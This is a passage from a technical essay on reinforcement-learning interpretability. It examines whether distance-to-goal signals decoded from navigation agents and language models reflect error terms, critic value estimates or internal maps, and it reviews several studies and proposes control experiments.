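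To make the comparison, an agent also has to predict where each action leads or learn a separate value for each action. The critic in Mirowski and colleagues' agents does neither. The comparison can instead take place during training. The low-level policy of Hyeon and colleagues learns to imitate recorded moves, with more weight on moves that led to a larger rise in value. The trained policy then outputs an action without comparing values.

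### A robot that a distance signal drives by design

An agent with a memory can also compare the current signal with the signal a moment ago. In *VLD*, Milikic, Patel and Frey (2025) built a robot controller that works much like this, and whose only information about the goal is this signal.

The navigation system has two parts, a distance predictor and a policy. The distance predictor compares the robot's current camera image with a picture taken at the goal and estimates how many steps apart they are. It learned this from about 3,000 hours of video, using the number of frames between two images as the correct answer. The policy is a separate network that Milikic and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning in simulation. It receives the distance as a single number, along with information about nearby obstacles and the robot's own movement.

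During training, the simulator supplied the distance, with artificial errors that imitated the predictor's, such as larger errors when the goal was out of view. Milikic and colleagues then switched to the real predictor without changing the policy's weights, and the robot reached 58.7% of its goals in one collection of scanned buildings and 76.2% in another. They also trained policies with generic noise that did not depend on what the camera could see. These policies did better than the others when the simulator supplied the distance, but with the predictor they succeeded in only 4.9% and 11.5% of runs. Their weights had not changed either, so the drop came from the distance input.

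The predicted distance is a single number that doesn't indicate which way to go, so the robot has to move to find the direction. It often turns in a full circle, compares the predictions, and sets off in the direction with the lowest one. This works because the prediction drops when part of the goal scene comes into view, whereas the true distance stays the same while the robot turns on the spot. Training with generic noise gave policies no reason to learn this behavior, which probably explains why they failed with the predictor.

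A constant error in every direction should make little difference to this comparison, but it would affect when the robot stops. Between 28% and 29% of the failures occurred because the robot saw a view that resembled the goal picture, predicted too small a distance, and stopped too early.

On a physical robot, the system reached the goal in 22 of 25 attempts, compared with 15 of 25 for FGPrompt-EF, which learns to navigate directly from the images. But searching for a direction can take a long time. On one of the five routes, its successful runs averaged 343 actions, compared with 75 for FGPrompt-EF and 28 for a human operator who knew the way.

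VLD is useful for calibrating a test for error terms because its policy is already known to depend on its distance input. If the test fails to detect that dependence, it is too weak to rule out an error term in an unfamiliar network. The test should also distinguish a shift in the whole signal, which ought mainly to affect stopping, from a change in how the signal varies with heading, which ought to redirect the robot.

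This agent is a less clean example of a network without a value estimate, because its policy network also outputs a value. Its reward combines progress towards the goal, a penalty that shrinks as the goal comes into view, and a bonus for success. A probe inside the network could pick up the distance input, the value estimate or a mixture of the two. The distance input itself is known, and an experimenter can replace it with any number.

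### Properties that would count for an error term

When a probe finds a distance signal in an unfamiliar network, four properties would favour interpreting it as an error signal rather than a value estimate. Of these, only an effect on the agent's actions is essential to that interpretation.

- The signal has a sign or a direction, so it differs between positions on opposite sides of the goal even when the distance is equal. A lack of direction does not rule out control, because VLD's policy can compare readings over time.
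- It is zero at the target, and the zero point moves when the target does. This is weak evidence if the only rewards are step penalties, since the value at the goal is then zero as well. A probe's output can also be zero there simply because the researcher fitted it to distances.
- It does not depend on what the goal is worth. If the reward doubles and the goal stays put, the error should stay the same, although the agent may respond to it more strongly, as the controller did when the weight on error rose.
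- Changing it changes what the agent does, in the way that the altered gap would require. Experimenters can check this by editing the network's activity. A value estimate that the agent uses to compare moves would also have an effect, so the edit has to separate a shift common to all actions from a change that favours one of them.

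## How value information gets into the network that chooses actions

An actor that moves one square at a time has little use for the exact distance to the goal, but a probe may still find that distance in the layers that feed the actor. The critic can put it there in several ways. Training the critic can directly shape layers it shares with the actor, designers can deliberately transfer value information from the critic to the actor, and the critic's estimates can change where the agent goes and therefore what it sees. Giving the critic its own network as a control removes only the first of these influences.

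### The critic's gradient in a shared trunk

Training adjusts a neural network's weights using *gradients*, which measure how a small change to each weight would affect the network's performance. In a shared trunk, every weight gets one gradient from the actor's objective and another from the critic's prediction error, and the update follows a weighted sum of the two. In *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Raileanu and Fergus (2021) describe the actor's gradients as sparse and noisy, and the critic's as denser and less noisy. The critic may therefore shape the trunk's features more than the actor does.

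Raileanu and Fergus were the first to point out that this can make an agent overfit to its training levels. Their example comes from Procgen, a set of 16 video games with computer-generated levels. In the game Ninja, the goal is always to the right and is worth ten points. Two levels open with the same scene in different colours, so the agent should move right in both. A trained agent finishes one level in 24 steps and the other in 50. With the discount factor of 0.999 used in these experiments, and assuming the agent always succeeds, the opening scenes have values of 9.76 and 9.51.

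The end of the level is off the screen, so the layout of the opening scene doesn't show how long the level is. A critic can predict both values correctly only if it recognises the level, perhaps by its black or blue background, and has memorised its length.

A probe could decode the number of remaining steps from such a critic, even though the network has only memorized those numbers for the training levels. It would have no memorized numbers for a new level, so testing the probe on levels the agent never trained on should reveal whether the signal is memorized.

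Raileanu and Fergus found signs of such memorising in agents trained with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard actor-critic method that limits how much each update can change the policy. After training on 200 levels, an agent's value estimate rose almost linearly with the step number during an episode, but an agent trained on 10,000 levels showed no such trend. They also found that, in most games, agents with larger value errors did better on new levels. This correlation is weaker evidence, because training on more levels makes memorising harder and also independently improves performance on new levels.

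### Separate networks and an advantage target

"Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning" gives the critic its own network and adds a second output to the actor's network, which predicts the advantage of the chosen action. Training this output gives the actor's network the steady signal that the critic's gradient provides when the two share a network. Advantage compares actions within a single state, so it should depend less than value on how many steps remain.

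How much less depends on the rewards. Suppose an otherwise perfect agent takes one step away from the goal, which lengthens its route by two steps. With discounting and no step penalty, the advantage of that step is

−R·γ<sup>d</sup>·(1 − γ²)

In the Ninja example, the mistake lowers the return by 0.0195 points when the goal is 24 steps away and by almost the same amount, 0.0190, when it is 50 steps away. At γ = 0.9 and R = 1, it lowers the return by 0.112 at five steps but only 0.023 at twenty, so a network that predicts advantage accurately would still need to encode distance. With a step penalty and no discount, the mistake always lowers the return by two penalties.

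Raileanu and Fergus also tried to remove information about time from the actor's features, using an *adversarial loss*. A small network, the discriminator, receives the actor's features from two moments in the same episode and estimates which came first. The actor's network is trained to produce features that keep this estimate at 50–50. If this succeeds completely, the features no longer reveal how far the episode has progressed or how many steps remain.

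Agents trained on 200 levels of each game, and scores were scaled so that PPO's average was 100. On new levels, the agent with separate networks and an advantage output scored 162.3, and adding the adversarial loss raised this to 163.7. Scores varied by about six points between runs, so the adversarial loss made little difference on average. When the actor's network predicted value instead of advantage, the agent did worse on new levels, even though the critic still had its own network.

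The results were less favourable in Maze and Heist, two of the games set in mazes. In Maze, the score on training levels fell from 9.1 with PPO to 6.6 with separate networks and 6.4 with the adversarial loss. In Heist it fell from 7.1 to 5.2 and 4.5. Scores on new levels stayed about the same in Maze and rose slightly in Heist. The agents may have lost memorised routes, useful features, or both.

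The adversarial loss is a poor way to tell a value estimate from an error term. An error term shrinks as the agent approaches the goal, so the discriminator could use either signal to tell which of two moments came first, and successful training would remove both. The loss may also have removed very little here, since Raileanu and Fergus gave it a weight of 0.001, the smallest they tried, because that weight produced the best scores overall.

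### Copying value into the actor on purpose

An earlier paper, *Phasic Policy Gradient* (Cobbe, Hilton and colleagues, 2020), found that simply splitting the networks made PPO train much worse on Procgen. According to Raileanu and Fergus, the split version made no visible progress in many of the games. Cobbe and colleagues suspected that sharing matters so much on Procgen because the agents learn from images. Separate networks often work well in environments with simpler inputs.

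They kept the networks separate but regularly transferred what the critic had learned, a process called *distillation*. After every 32 rounds of ordinary training, the actor's network goes through an extra phase in which it learns to predict value through an additional output. The loss for this phase is

value error + β × change in the action probabilities

where β sets how strongly training resists changes to the policy. The additional output exists only to shape the actor's features, and the agent doesn't use it to choose actions.

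The extra phase comes close to building a value estimate into the actor's network by design. After this phase, a probe should be able to estimate value more accurately from that network, although the agent behaves almost exactly as before. Later training can then build on the new features, and the method learned faster than PPO in nearly every game. The faster learning doesn't show that the actor uses the value estimate itself, because learning to predict value may also produce other useful features, such as the positions of objects.

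In the later comparison by Raileanu and Fergus, distillation scored highest on training levels, with 144.5 against 131.0 for separate networks with an advantage output. On new levels it scored lower than the separate networks, 152.2 against 162.3. Value information seems to have helped most on levels the agent had trained on.

*DNA* (2022), for example, also trains two networks and then distills knowledge from the critic into the actor in a separate phase.

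Cobbe and colleagues also built a version with a single trunk, which performed almost as well. It blocks the critic's gradient from the trunk during ordinary training but lets it through during the extra phase, when the critic trains every layer of the trunk. A description of this agent could truthfully mention a blocked critic gradient, so anyone who probes such an agent needs to check its whole training schedule.

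### The data that the critic leads the agent to collect

Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025), in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, measured what the actor and critic encode when they are separate networks. They trained PPO agents on Procgen and estimated the mutual information between the networks' features and four quantities. The table shows how each measure changed compared with agents whose actor and critic share a trunk.

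| What the features reveal | Actor's own network | Critic's own network |
|---|---|---|
| Which training level the agent is in | −20% | +35% |
| How much discounted reward the agent goes on to collect | +37% | +41% |
| Which action led from one moment to the next | +23% | −48% |
| Whether two moments directly followed each other | −96% | +324% |

Most of these changes fit the different jobs of actor and critic. Garcin and colleagues illustrate the difference with an inspector on an assembly line, who accepts or rejects one part at a time. The smallest representation that lets an actor do this perfectly has two codes, one for "accept" and one for "reject". A critic also needs to know how many parts are left, because each offers another chance of reward. But a code that preserves only the value doesn't show whether the current part is faulty.

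The 37% increase is surprising because no value gradient reached the actor's network. The only remaining link from the critic to the actor was the advantage, which is calculated from the critic's estimates and used to update the actor. Garcin and colleagues considered two ways this link could matter. Learning from the advantages might lead the actor's network to extract more value information from the same observations. Or the advantages might change the policy so that the agent collects observations that reveal more about future reward.

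To tell these explanations apart, they measured how much information about value the observations contained and what fraction of it the actor's features kept. The fraction was 89.3% (standard error 2 points) with a shared trunk and 90.1% (standard error 4 points) with separate networks. The observations contained more value information, and the actor's network had apparently not become better at extracting it, which supports the explanation based on data. The same method did detect a drop in the fraction of information about the training level that the features kept, from 65.2% to 52.3%.

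In a maze, for example, a change in policy could have this effect. An agent that wanders may take ten steps to reach the goal from a given square one time and fifty the next, so the view from that square predicts future reward poorly. If the agent instead goes straight to the goal, it always takes ten steps, and the same view predicts the reward well.

This also suggests a simpler explanation, that the agents with separate networks were better players. They did score higher, so skill may account for part of the increase, but probably not all of it. In another experiment, Garcin and colleagues gave the critic an additional objective that makes its features reflect differences in value between states. In most cases this increased the value information in the observations, although the objective lowered the agents' scores when used alone.

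The evidence against direct transfer is less certain. The actor's features already kept about 90% of the available value information, which left little room for an increase. The mutual information estimates are also imprecise for images, and in some cases the features appeared to contain more information than the observations they came from, which is impossible. Garcin and colleagues conclude only that the result "appears to disprove" transfer, at least in PPO.

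The 90% figure matters for probing because the trained actors kept nearly all the available information about value, even though the assembly-line actor could work perfectly without any. Networks evidently don't discard information just because their task doesn't require it, so an actor can contain a distance signal it doesn't need.

### Why separate networks failed in one study and worked in another

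Garcin and colleagues found that PPO with separate networks beat a shared network with four times as many parameters, whereas Cobbe and colleagues found that separation badly hurt training. The number of training passes may explain much of the difference. Garcin and colleagues trained the separate actor for one pass over each batch of data and the critic for nine, the same settings Raileanu and Fergus had chosen. Cobbe and colleagues had also found that actors gain little from more than one pass, while critics benefit from several. Training lasted 100 million steps in the study by Cobbe and colleagues and 25 million in the one by Garcin and colleagues.

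The agents with a shared trunk made three passes for both tasks, so the agents with separate networks differed from them in training schedule as well as architecture. The comparison therefore cannot show how much each difference contributed to the 37% figure.

An experimenter also has to check that the control agent navigates about as well as the agent it is compared with. If an agent with separate networks never learns to reach the goal, the absence of a distance signal in it shows very little.

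### Expected reward in a model without a critic

In language models, the whole answer to a prompt can count as one episode, with a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise. The value of a prompt is then the model's chance of answering it correctly. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, when developers train a model on human feedback with PPO, the critic is often an extra output on the model itself, so the policy and critic again share a trunk.

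*Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (Choi, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) replaced the critic with a linear probe. The probe takes the language model's hidden states from the end of the prompt and the end of its reasoning, plus a measure of how uncertain the model was about each word. It learns to predict the reward that *other* answers to the same prompt received, so it estimates how well the model does on that prompt in general. Fitting the probe doesn't change the language model.

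On one set of mathematics problems, the probe's predictions for a model with about four billion parameters had a correlation of 0.87 with the model's actual success rate. The correlation was 0.68 for a separate critic, built from a full copy of the language model and trained on the same examples. The probe had the higher correlation in 18 of 20 combinations of model and dataset. The probe has an advantage in this comparison because it uses information from the model's reasoning, while the critic receives only the prompt. The reasoning states were the most informative single input, much more informative than the prompt states.

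Choi and colleagues also used the probe's predictions in training, as the baseline for judging whether an answer did better than expected. The resulting model averaged 50.1 on seven mathematics tests, compared with 49.3 for a model trained by PPO with a critic of the same size. The probe's accuracy stayed stable as the model improved.

This shows that an actor can contain a usable value estimate without receiving any value gradient during that stage of training. The models had already gone through other training, so the result doesn't show where the estimate came from. It also doesn't show whether the model uses the estimate. The estimate is of the chance of success rather than distance, so the result isn't direct evidence about navigation.

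Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, compared two models trained from the same original model in different reinforcement learning runs. In each model, they identified the individual units that best predict reward. The two sets of units overlapped more than expected by chance, so some of the information about reward may have been present before either run began.

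### What training controls can show

Researchers can limit the critic's influence by using separate networks or blocking its gradient throughout training. They can also train the agent without a critic, using either *imitation learning*, in which the agent learns to copy recorded moves, or a policy gradient method that directly uses the rewards of whole episodes.

On the error reading, the distance signal should survive all of these changes if the agent still navigates well in the same way, because the actor's own training would produce it. The signal should also survive on the map reading, because the actor still has to account for where it is and where the goal is. On the value reading, the signal should weaken, but each control leaves some way for it to persist.

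| Control | What the value reading predicts | How distance could still get into the actor |
|---|---|---|
| Separate networks | A weaker signal than in a shared trunk | The critic still affects the advantages and the data |
| Critic's gradient blocked | A weaker signal in the trunk | As above |
| Imitation learning | Little signal beyond what copying the moves requires | The recorded routes and action probabilities can reflect distance |
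| Policy gradient without a critic | A weaker signal, because no network learns V | Shorter routes earn more, so distance still affects training |

When the gradient is blocked, the critic's output layer can still learn, but only from the features that the actor's training produces. If that output is a single linear layer, it acts as a linear probe for value, and its error is a useful measure of how much value information those features make available. However, a poor critic gives less reliable advantages, so the agent may learn more slowly or explore differently.

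Imitation learning looks cleaner because it needs no rewards. But the moves being copied can still reveal value. Xu and colleagues point out that, for an ideal agent that balances reward against randomness,

log π(a|s) = (Q(s, a) − V(s))/τ

Here π(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s, Q(s, a) is the value of taking that action, and τ sets how random the agent is. This value includes a bonus for randomness. The probabilities contain information only about differences between values, but under discounting those differences shrink as the distance to the goal grows.

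In a simplified example, an agent chooses between a step towards the goal and a step away from it, with probabilities proportional to e<sup>Q/τ</sup>. Q is the ordinary discounted value if the agent takes the shortest route afterwards, with γ = 0.9, R = 1 and τ = 0.1. The agent chooses the correct step 71% of the time when it is seven steps from the goal, but only 52% of the time at thirty steps. An imitator that reproduces these probabilities has to encode something that varies with distance, even though it has never received a reward or trained a critic. Training the imitator on recordings from a route planner that always takes the best step would avoid this problem, as long as the planner doesn't choose at random between equally short routes.

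A policy gradient method without a critic still needs a measure of how well an episode went. In one common approach, which Choi and colleagues describe for language models, the agent attempts the same task several times and training compares each reward with the average. That average estimates the value of the starting state, but no network has to learn it. In a maze where the reward is discounted at each step, a seven-step route earns 0.48 and a nine-step route 0.39, so training favours the shorter one. The actor could become sensitive to distance as a result, or it could learn only the correct turn at each junction.

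If the actor still encodes distance after one of these controls, the result therefore rules out only the influence that the control removed. A result in which the signal disappears but the agent navigates equally well is more informative, because it shows that an agent can do the task without the signal. Even then, the original agent may have used the signal, since two networks can solve the same maze in different ways.

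An experimenter can rule out differences in data by training two imitators on the same recordings and giving only one of them an extra value output. If distance is easier to decode from that imitator, the value gradient is responsible. If it is equally easy to decode from both, the value gradient was not needed, but the signal could still be an error term, a map, or a by-product of the recorded routes.

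## What a distance probe can and cannot show

By 2018, researchers were decoding the distance to a goal from navigation agents trained by reinforcement learning. In the early studies, they tested whether a network had learned where things are by comparing probes on different agents. Whether a value estimate could have produced the same results is a separate question, and the answer depends on which layers they probed and what those layers had learned to predict.

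### Distance and value in the same network

Banino, Barry and colleagues (2018), in *Vector-based navigation using grid-like representations in artificial agents*, tested a theory from neuroscience that an animal heads for a remembered place by comparing its current grid-cell activity with the activity it had there. *Grid cells* are neurons that fire at regularly spaced locations as an animal moves around. The agent had one network that tracked its position and developed grid-like units. A second network received the first one's current activity and a copy of its activity from the last time the agent reached the goal. This second network chose the actions and output the value estimate.

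The agent searched a square arena for an unmarked goal and restarted from a random spot after each visit. Banino and colleagues decoded the straight-line distance and direction to the goal from the second network shortly after each restart. They compared the results with those for an agent whose position code imitated *place cells*, which typically fire around a single location. The correlation between decoded and true values was higher in the grid-cell agent, by 0.17 for distance and 0.22 for direction. These differences grew to 0.44 and 0.52 in mazes with several rooms.

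The distance result is consistent with a value estimate as well as an error signal. The probed network had to output value, and Banino and colleagues note that a heatmap of this output in one multi-room maze approximates straight-line distance to the goal. Their main text doesn't compare the output with the probe. The agent with the weaker distance signal was also the worse navigator, averaging 259 points in one type of multi-room maze against 347 for the grid-cell agent. If an agent wanders more, its value estimate should also follow distance less closely.

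The distance signal was also related to behaviour. In episodes where the decoding error was smaller, the agent headed for the goal more accurately over the next few steps, although the correlation was only about 0.22 in size. Banino and colleagues also silenced a quarter of the units in the remembered goal code. Silencing the most grid-like units lowered the distance correlation to 0.38, compared with 0.45 for a random quarter, and lowered the score from 152.5 to 126.1. An error term could explain both findings, but so could a poor record of the goal's location, which should worsen the distance signal, the value estimate and the route together.

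The value estimate V doesn't specify a direction, so the network must have encoded more than V. But a map would be enough to explain the directional information, since the network received codes for both the agent's position and the goal's as inputs.

Wayne, Hung and colleagues (2018), in *Unsupervised Predictive Memory in a Goal-Directed Agent*, decoded the goal's location from an agent, MERLIN. Its memory system learns to predict what the agent will observe and how much reward it will collect, and a separate policy reads from this memory system. In mazes with up to seven rooms, a small neural network classified the goal's position relative to the agent into 16 directions and 22 distances. Another network located the goal on a 15 × 15 map with an average error of 1.67 units, and its accuracy improved as the agent revisited the goal. Decoding from the image-processing layers alone was much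 less accurate, so the agent's current view cannot account for most of the result.

MERLIN's reward prediction rose as the agent approached a goal it couldn't yet see, so the prediction tracked something related to distance. Wayne and colleagues trained a network to reconstruct the memory system's internal state from this prediction alone. The reconstruction explained more of the variance in the state when MERLIN's training had put more weight on predicting reward. They did not check whether the goal decoder found any information that the reward prediction lacked.

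The study also included an agent that would have made a useful control. Errors in this agent's reward prediction could not change its internal state, and the prediction did not become selectively sensitive to the part of the image that showed the goal. Decoding the goal's location from this agent would have shown how much of the location information depended on learning to predict reward.

The probe and the critic are even closer in *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*. There, Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues trained an agent on images of a nine-room maze and used linear regression to predict path distance from its features. The test error was lower than with features from a standard actor-critic agent or from an untrained image network. However, the probed features are one of the two parts of the critic. The critic's output f multiplies a vector for the state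 and action, φ(s, a), by a vector for the goal, ψ(g), and adds up the products:

f = φ(s, a) · ψ(g)

Training pushes f towards the logarithm of the discounted probability of reaching the goal, minus a constant that depends only on the goal. If the agent needs d steps and then stays at the goal, this probability is γ<sup>d</sup>, so

f = d·log γ + constant

For a single goal, a linear probe could recover distance by using a rescaled copy of the critic's goal vector as its weights. This relation would only be approximate, because the data came from many imperfect policies. Still, successful value training should let a linear probe decode distance well here. The study did not compare the probe with the critic's output, and it did not probe the actor, which was a separate network.

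### A map inside a language model

Arghal and colleagues studied an agent that had no critic they could measure. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI, the full layout of a maze as text and asked for one move at a time. The mazes ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares. Probes predicted the path distance with an average error of about three steps. The smallest average error, 2.67 steps, came from a neural-network probe on activity recorded after the model had reasoned about its move.

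These probes explained only 36% to 47% of the variance in distance. Some of that explained variance may reflect maze size, if the probes covered the whole range of sizes. Larger mazes allow longer routes, so a probe that detected only maze size would do better than one that always predicted the average distance. Separate scores for each maze size would settle this.

The researchers also decoded a map of each maze, one square at a time. They gave a probe the model's activity and a square's coordinates, and the probe predicted whether that square held the agent, the goal, a wall or open floor. On 11 × 11 mazes, a neural-network probe identified 75.7% of squares correctly and a linear probe 39.1%. Even in the largest mazes, the best guesses for the agent's and goal's positions were off by less than two squares on average, but walls were harder to recover.

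If the model uses an internal map, positions this accurate would let a probe estimate distance to within a few steps. The model's moves also fit the decoded map. On average, 82.5% of them were optimal on it, as were 57.9% of the moves that were mistakes in the real maze. The model may have been choosing sensible moves from an imprecise map.

One result fits less well with the idea that the probes calculate distance from the model's map. After the model had reasoned, the accuracy of the decoded map dropped from 75% to 60%, but the average error of the distance probes fell slightly, when it should probably have grown. The evidence is mixed, because the variance explained rose for the linear probe but fell for the neural-network probe. A distance probe's estimate might also be based partly on the number of planned moves, since a decoder of upcoming moves predicted the length of the route with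 a median error of one step.

A value-like signal is also possible. The model's moves became less accurate as the distance grew towards 20 steps, so its chance of arriving probably fell too. Arghal and colleagues did not measure any estimate of that chance. They could have fitted a probe to whether the agent reached the goal, much as Choi and colleagues did for mathematics problems, and compared it with the distance probe.

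### Why a fixed maze gives almost perfect scores

The map reading is especially hard to exclude when the walls never change, as Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) demonstrated in *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?*. They studied simulated robots that learn from recordings to reach any goal in a fixed maze. In a large maze for a four-legged robot, a neural-network probe for distance scored between 0.997 and 0.999 on all three of these goal codes:

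- the goal's two raw coordinates
- a random projection, which scrambles the goal's description with fixed random weights
- a code that another network had learned specifically to reflect distances.

This maze has 736 squares, which form about 270,000 pairs, each with a fixed path distance. A flexible probe can memorize all these distances, and all three codes identify the goal's square well enough for the probe to look them up.

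A probe that has memorized the distances in a maze can also be accurate on new recordings from that maze, because the distances haven't changed. Testing it after changing the walls would reveal the memorization. In the opening example, removing the wall shortens the route from seven steps to three without changing either position, so a probe that had memorized the old maze would still output seven.

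Sakib and colleagues avoided fitting a probe by working with goal codes whose entries already had a known meaning. Their exact code lists the path distance from each of up to 256 landmarks to the goal. They then estimated the distance from the agent to the goal with

d̂(s, g) = min<sub>i</sub> [d(a<sub>i</sub>, s) + φ<sub>i</sub>(g)]

Here a<sub>i</sub> is a landmark, d(a<sub>i</sub>, s) is its true distance from the agent, and φ<sub>i</sub>(g) is its distance from the goal as given by the code. Suppose the agent is two steps from landmark A and three from landmark B, and the code gives the goal's distance as nine steps from A and four from B. The route through A takes 11 steps and the route through B takes seven, so the estimate is the smaller number, seven. A route through a landmark is never shorter than the shortest route to the goal, and it is equally short if the landmark lies on that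 route. With a landmark on every square, the formula reproduced the true distances up to rounding error.

For a code made of random numbers, the decoded distances had a rank correlation of 0.004 with the true ones. Unlike the probe, the formula can therefore distinguish a code that contains distances from one that only identifies the goal. But the formula can't replace a probe on hidden activity, because nobody knows in advance which landmark, if any, a hidden unit refers to.

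### Giving a policy the wrong distances

With this formula, Sakib and colleagues could measure and vary how much distance information they gave an agent. They trained agents with GCIVL, which learns a value function and then imitates the recorded moves that score well under it, and with the contrastive method from the nine-room experiment. In the large maze, agents given exact distances reached 30.0% of goals under GCIVL and 80.8% under the contrastive method. Agents given the learned code reached 32.2% and 82.2%.

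The researchers then added errors to the exact distances, either to all of them or only to the longest quarter. They used four strengths of error with each training method and trained new agents for each of the sixteen settings. Every average success rate stayed within 7.6 points of the original, and every confidence interval for the difference included zero. The strongest errors in the longest quarter partly reversed the order of distant goals, giving a rank correlation of −0.41, while nearby goals stayed almost perfectly ordered. In that setting, success fell by 6.4 points under GCIVL and 5.1 under the contrastive method. Under GCIVL, agents given a code of random numbers succeeded 31.9% of the time, so the agents seem to have needed little more than a label for the goal.

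The experiment could have missed moderate effects. A drop of 7.6 points is a quarter of GCIVL's original success rate, and several confidence intervals extended beyond the five-point tolerance the researchers had set. A simpler maze may be an exception. The contrastive method averaged 43% there with exact distances and between 15% and 32% with corrupted ones, but the uncorrupted runs varied widely and each corrupted setting had only two runs.

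How a network receives its inputs also mattered. Better distances helped when the actor and critic could use attention to select entries from the goal code. In that setup, GCIVL reached 63% with exact distances but only 36% with the learned code.

These experiments corrupted an input but did not intervene on the hidden activity. Because the corruption stayed fixed throughout training, each new agent could learn what its own corrupted code meant. Its hidden layers could still have used the goal's identity and the agent's position to compute the distance, and the actor could have used the result. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about whether a distance signal inside the network is an error term.

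The agent's position seems to matter. A random code for the agent's own square, instead of the goal's, raised success by about 40 points under GCIVL. Random codes contain no distances, so the benefit must have come from making the agent's positions easier to tell apart.

### Baselines for a distance claim

The attention mechanism shows how easily a result can look more impressive than it is. The network could have used it to carry out the landmark calculation, and in two trained agents it did give the correct landmark 1.59 and 1.43 times as much attention as chance would predict. But it gave even more, 2.52 and 1.85 times chance, to the landmark nearest the goal. Sakib and colleagues concluded that the agents were attending to the area around the goal, not calculating a shortest path. A claim about distance needs similar comparisons with simpler explanations:

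- An untrained network with the same architecture. Random weights can preserve much of the input, so a probe may succeed before the agent has learned anything. The nine-room experiment included this comparison.
- The raw observation. The agent in *A deep reinforcement learning account of competition and integration* receives its distance to the goal as an input at every step. A probe could find that number in any layer that passes it along. For an agent with memory, the baseline should include earlier observations as well.
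- The apparent size of the goal. A goal one metre wide fills about 28 degrees of the view from two metres away and 14 degrees from four. A network that only registers how much of the image the goal fills would therefore support a good distance probe. Experimenters can change the goal's real size or test the probe when the goal is out of sight.
- The time since the episode began. If an agent always starts 20 steps from the goal and takes the shortest route, the remaining distance is 20 minus the number of steps taken. Counting steps is then enough, unless the starting distance varies.
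- Random labels. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed *control tasks*, in which a probe has to learn arbitrary answers. In a maze, an experimenter could assign a random number to each pair of agent and goal squares, and train the same kind of probe to predict it in new recordings. If the probe succeeds, it can memorize, and its success with distance means much less.

Random labels are a weak check on the map explanation because they are harder to learn than distance, which changes gradually from square to square, so a probe might fail on the labels and still be able to calculate distance from two positions. Another control is to decode the distance to squares that have never been the goal. If the probe predicts those distances equally well, a map would explain the result. The squares should be spread across the maze, because the distance to a square next to the goal is almost the same as the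 distance to the goal.

Probing the agent at several points during training also helps. In *A Role of Environmental Complexity on Representation Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Liu and Borisyuk (2024) trained agents to reach a hidden target that was always in the same corner. Units in the last layer shared by the actor and critic developed stable responses to the agent's location early in training, before navigation strategies had fully developed. The study did not include a distance probe, but with a fixed target, location alone determines distance. A probe would probably work before the agent had learned to use the shortcut through the maze, so success at that stage would be weak evidence of a mechanism for reaching the goal.

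### Testing the probe against the critic

None of these baselines removes the value estimate. To do that, a researcher can ask whether the network's activity contains information about distance that is missing from the critic's output. The test needs the true distance d, the critic's output V and the network's activity at many moments. It has three steps:

1. Fit a curve, g(V), that predicts distance from V. The curve can have any shape as long as it never changes direction. This covers both the exponential and linear formulas, as well as progress rewards that make value rise with distance.
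2. Subtract the prediction from the true distance. The leftover is d − g(V).
3. Train a probe to predict the leftover from the activity and V together, and test it on new mazes.

If the activity contains no information about distance beyond V, the probe should do no better than always guessing zero.

For example, suppose the goal is worth ten points and each step costs one, without discounting. One corridor to the goal is dry and the other is icy, and half of all moves on the ice fail. An icy square takes two steps to cross on average, so V is 10 − d in the dry corridor and 10 − 2d in the icy one. Take four situations that occur equally often:

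| Corridor | Distance | V | Distance predicted from V | Leftover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 2 | 8 | 1.5 | +0.5 |
| Icy | 1 | 8 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Dry | 4 | 6 | 3 | +1 |
| Icy | 2 | 6 | 3 | −1 |

The curve explains 47% of the variance in distance. If the network contains only V, the probe can't improve on this, because positive and negative leftovers are equally likely at each value. If the network also contains the distance, the probe can subtract the curve's prediction from it and get all four leftovers right. The probe needs V as well as distance to do this, because the two situations at a distance of two have different leftovers, +0.5 and −1.

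A positive result would rule out V as the only source of the decoded distance, but it would not establish an error term. Activity that contained both V and the type of floor would also pass the test, because the probe could learn that the distance is 10 − V on a dry floor and half of that on ice. A critic has to recognise ice to predict value accurately, so features learned for the critic could produce a positive result. A map of the maze could also produce one.

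Mistakes in the critic's final layer could also produce a positive result. The earlier layers may contain everything needed for an accurate value estimate while the final layer combines it badly. Their activity would then predict some of the leftover, even though it contained only information about value. To check for this, a researcher can train a new value predictor on the same activity, using the rewards the agent later collected, and repeat the test with that predictor in place of V.

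The test can show little if there is one goal with one reward and the agent reliably takes the shortest route. Without the ice, V is 10 − d everywhere, so the curve recovers every distance exactly and the leftover is zero whether the network contains an error term, a map or only a value estimate. An imperfect critic would produce a nonzero leftover, but only because its value estimates are inaccurate.

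A very strong link between value and distance causes almost the same difficulty as a perfect one. Suppose distances have a standard deviation of five steps and V explains 99% of their variance. The part of distance that V doesn't explain then has a standard deviation of only half a step. A probe with errors of about three steps, like those on the language model, would probably miss it.

This test would have been hard to apply in the older experiments, because every visit to the goal earned ten points in both Wayne and colleagues' mazes and Banino and colleagues' arena. The test works best when the experimenter deliberately weakens the link between distance and value, for instance by changing how much the goal is worth.

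## Changing the reward while the distance stays the same

If an experimenter changes only the goal's reward, the value changes, but the path distance and the gap a controller would have to close stay the same. The value formulas can convert the change in value into a number of steps.

### The exchange rate between reward and distance

Suppose a task has discounting but no step penalty, and the goal's reward rises from R to kR. The value at distance d becomes kR·γ<sup>d</sup>. With the original reward, the agent would have that value at a shorter distance d′, where

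R·γ<sup>d′</sup> = kR·γ<sup>d</sup>, so d − d′ = ln k / (−ln γ)

Doubling the reward therefore raises the value as much as moving the agent 6.6 steps closer at γ = 0.9, or 69 steps closer at γ = 0.99. For a given γ, the number of steps is the same at every distance, because each step of delay removes the same fraction of the value.

With a step penalty c and no discount, an extra reward of ΔR offsets the penalty for ΔR/c steps. In the opening maze, one more point at the goal offsets one step. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and loses 0.1 points per step. For that agent, ignoring any discount, an extra point offsets ten steps.

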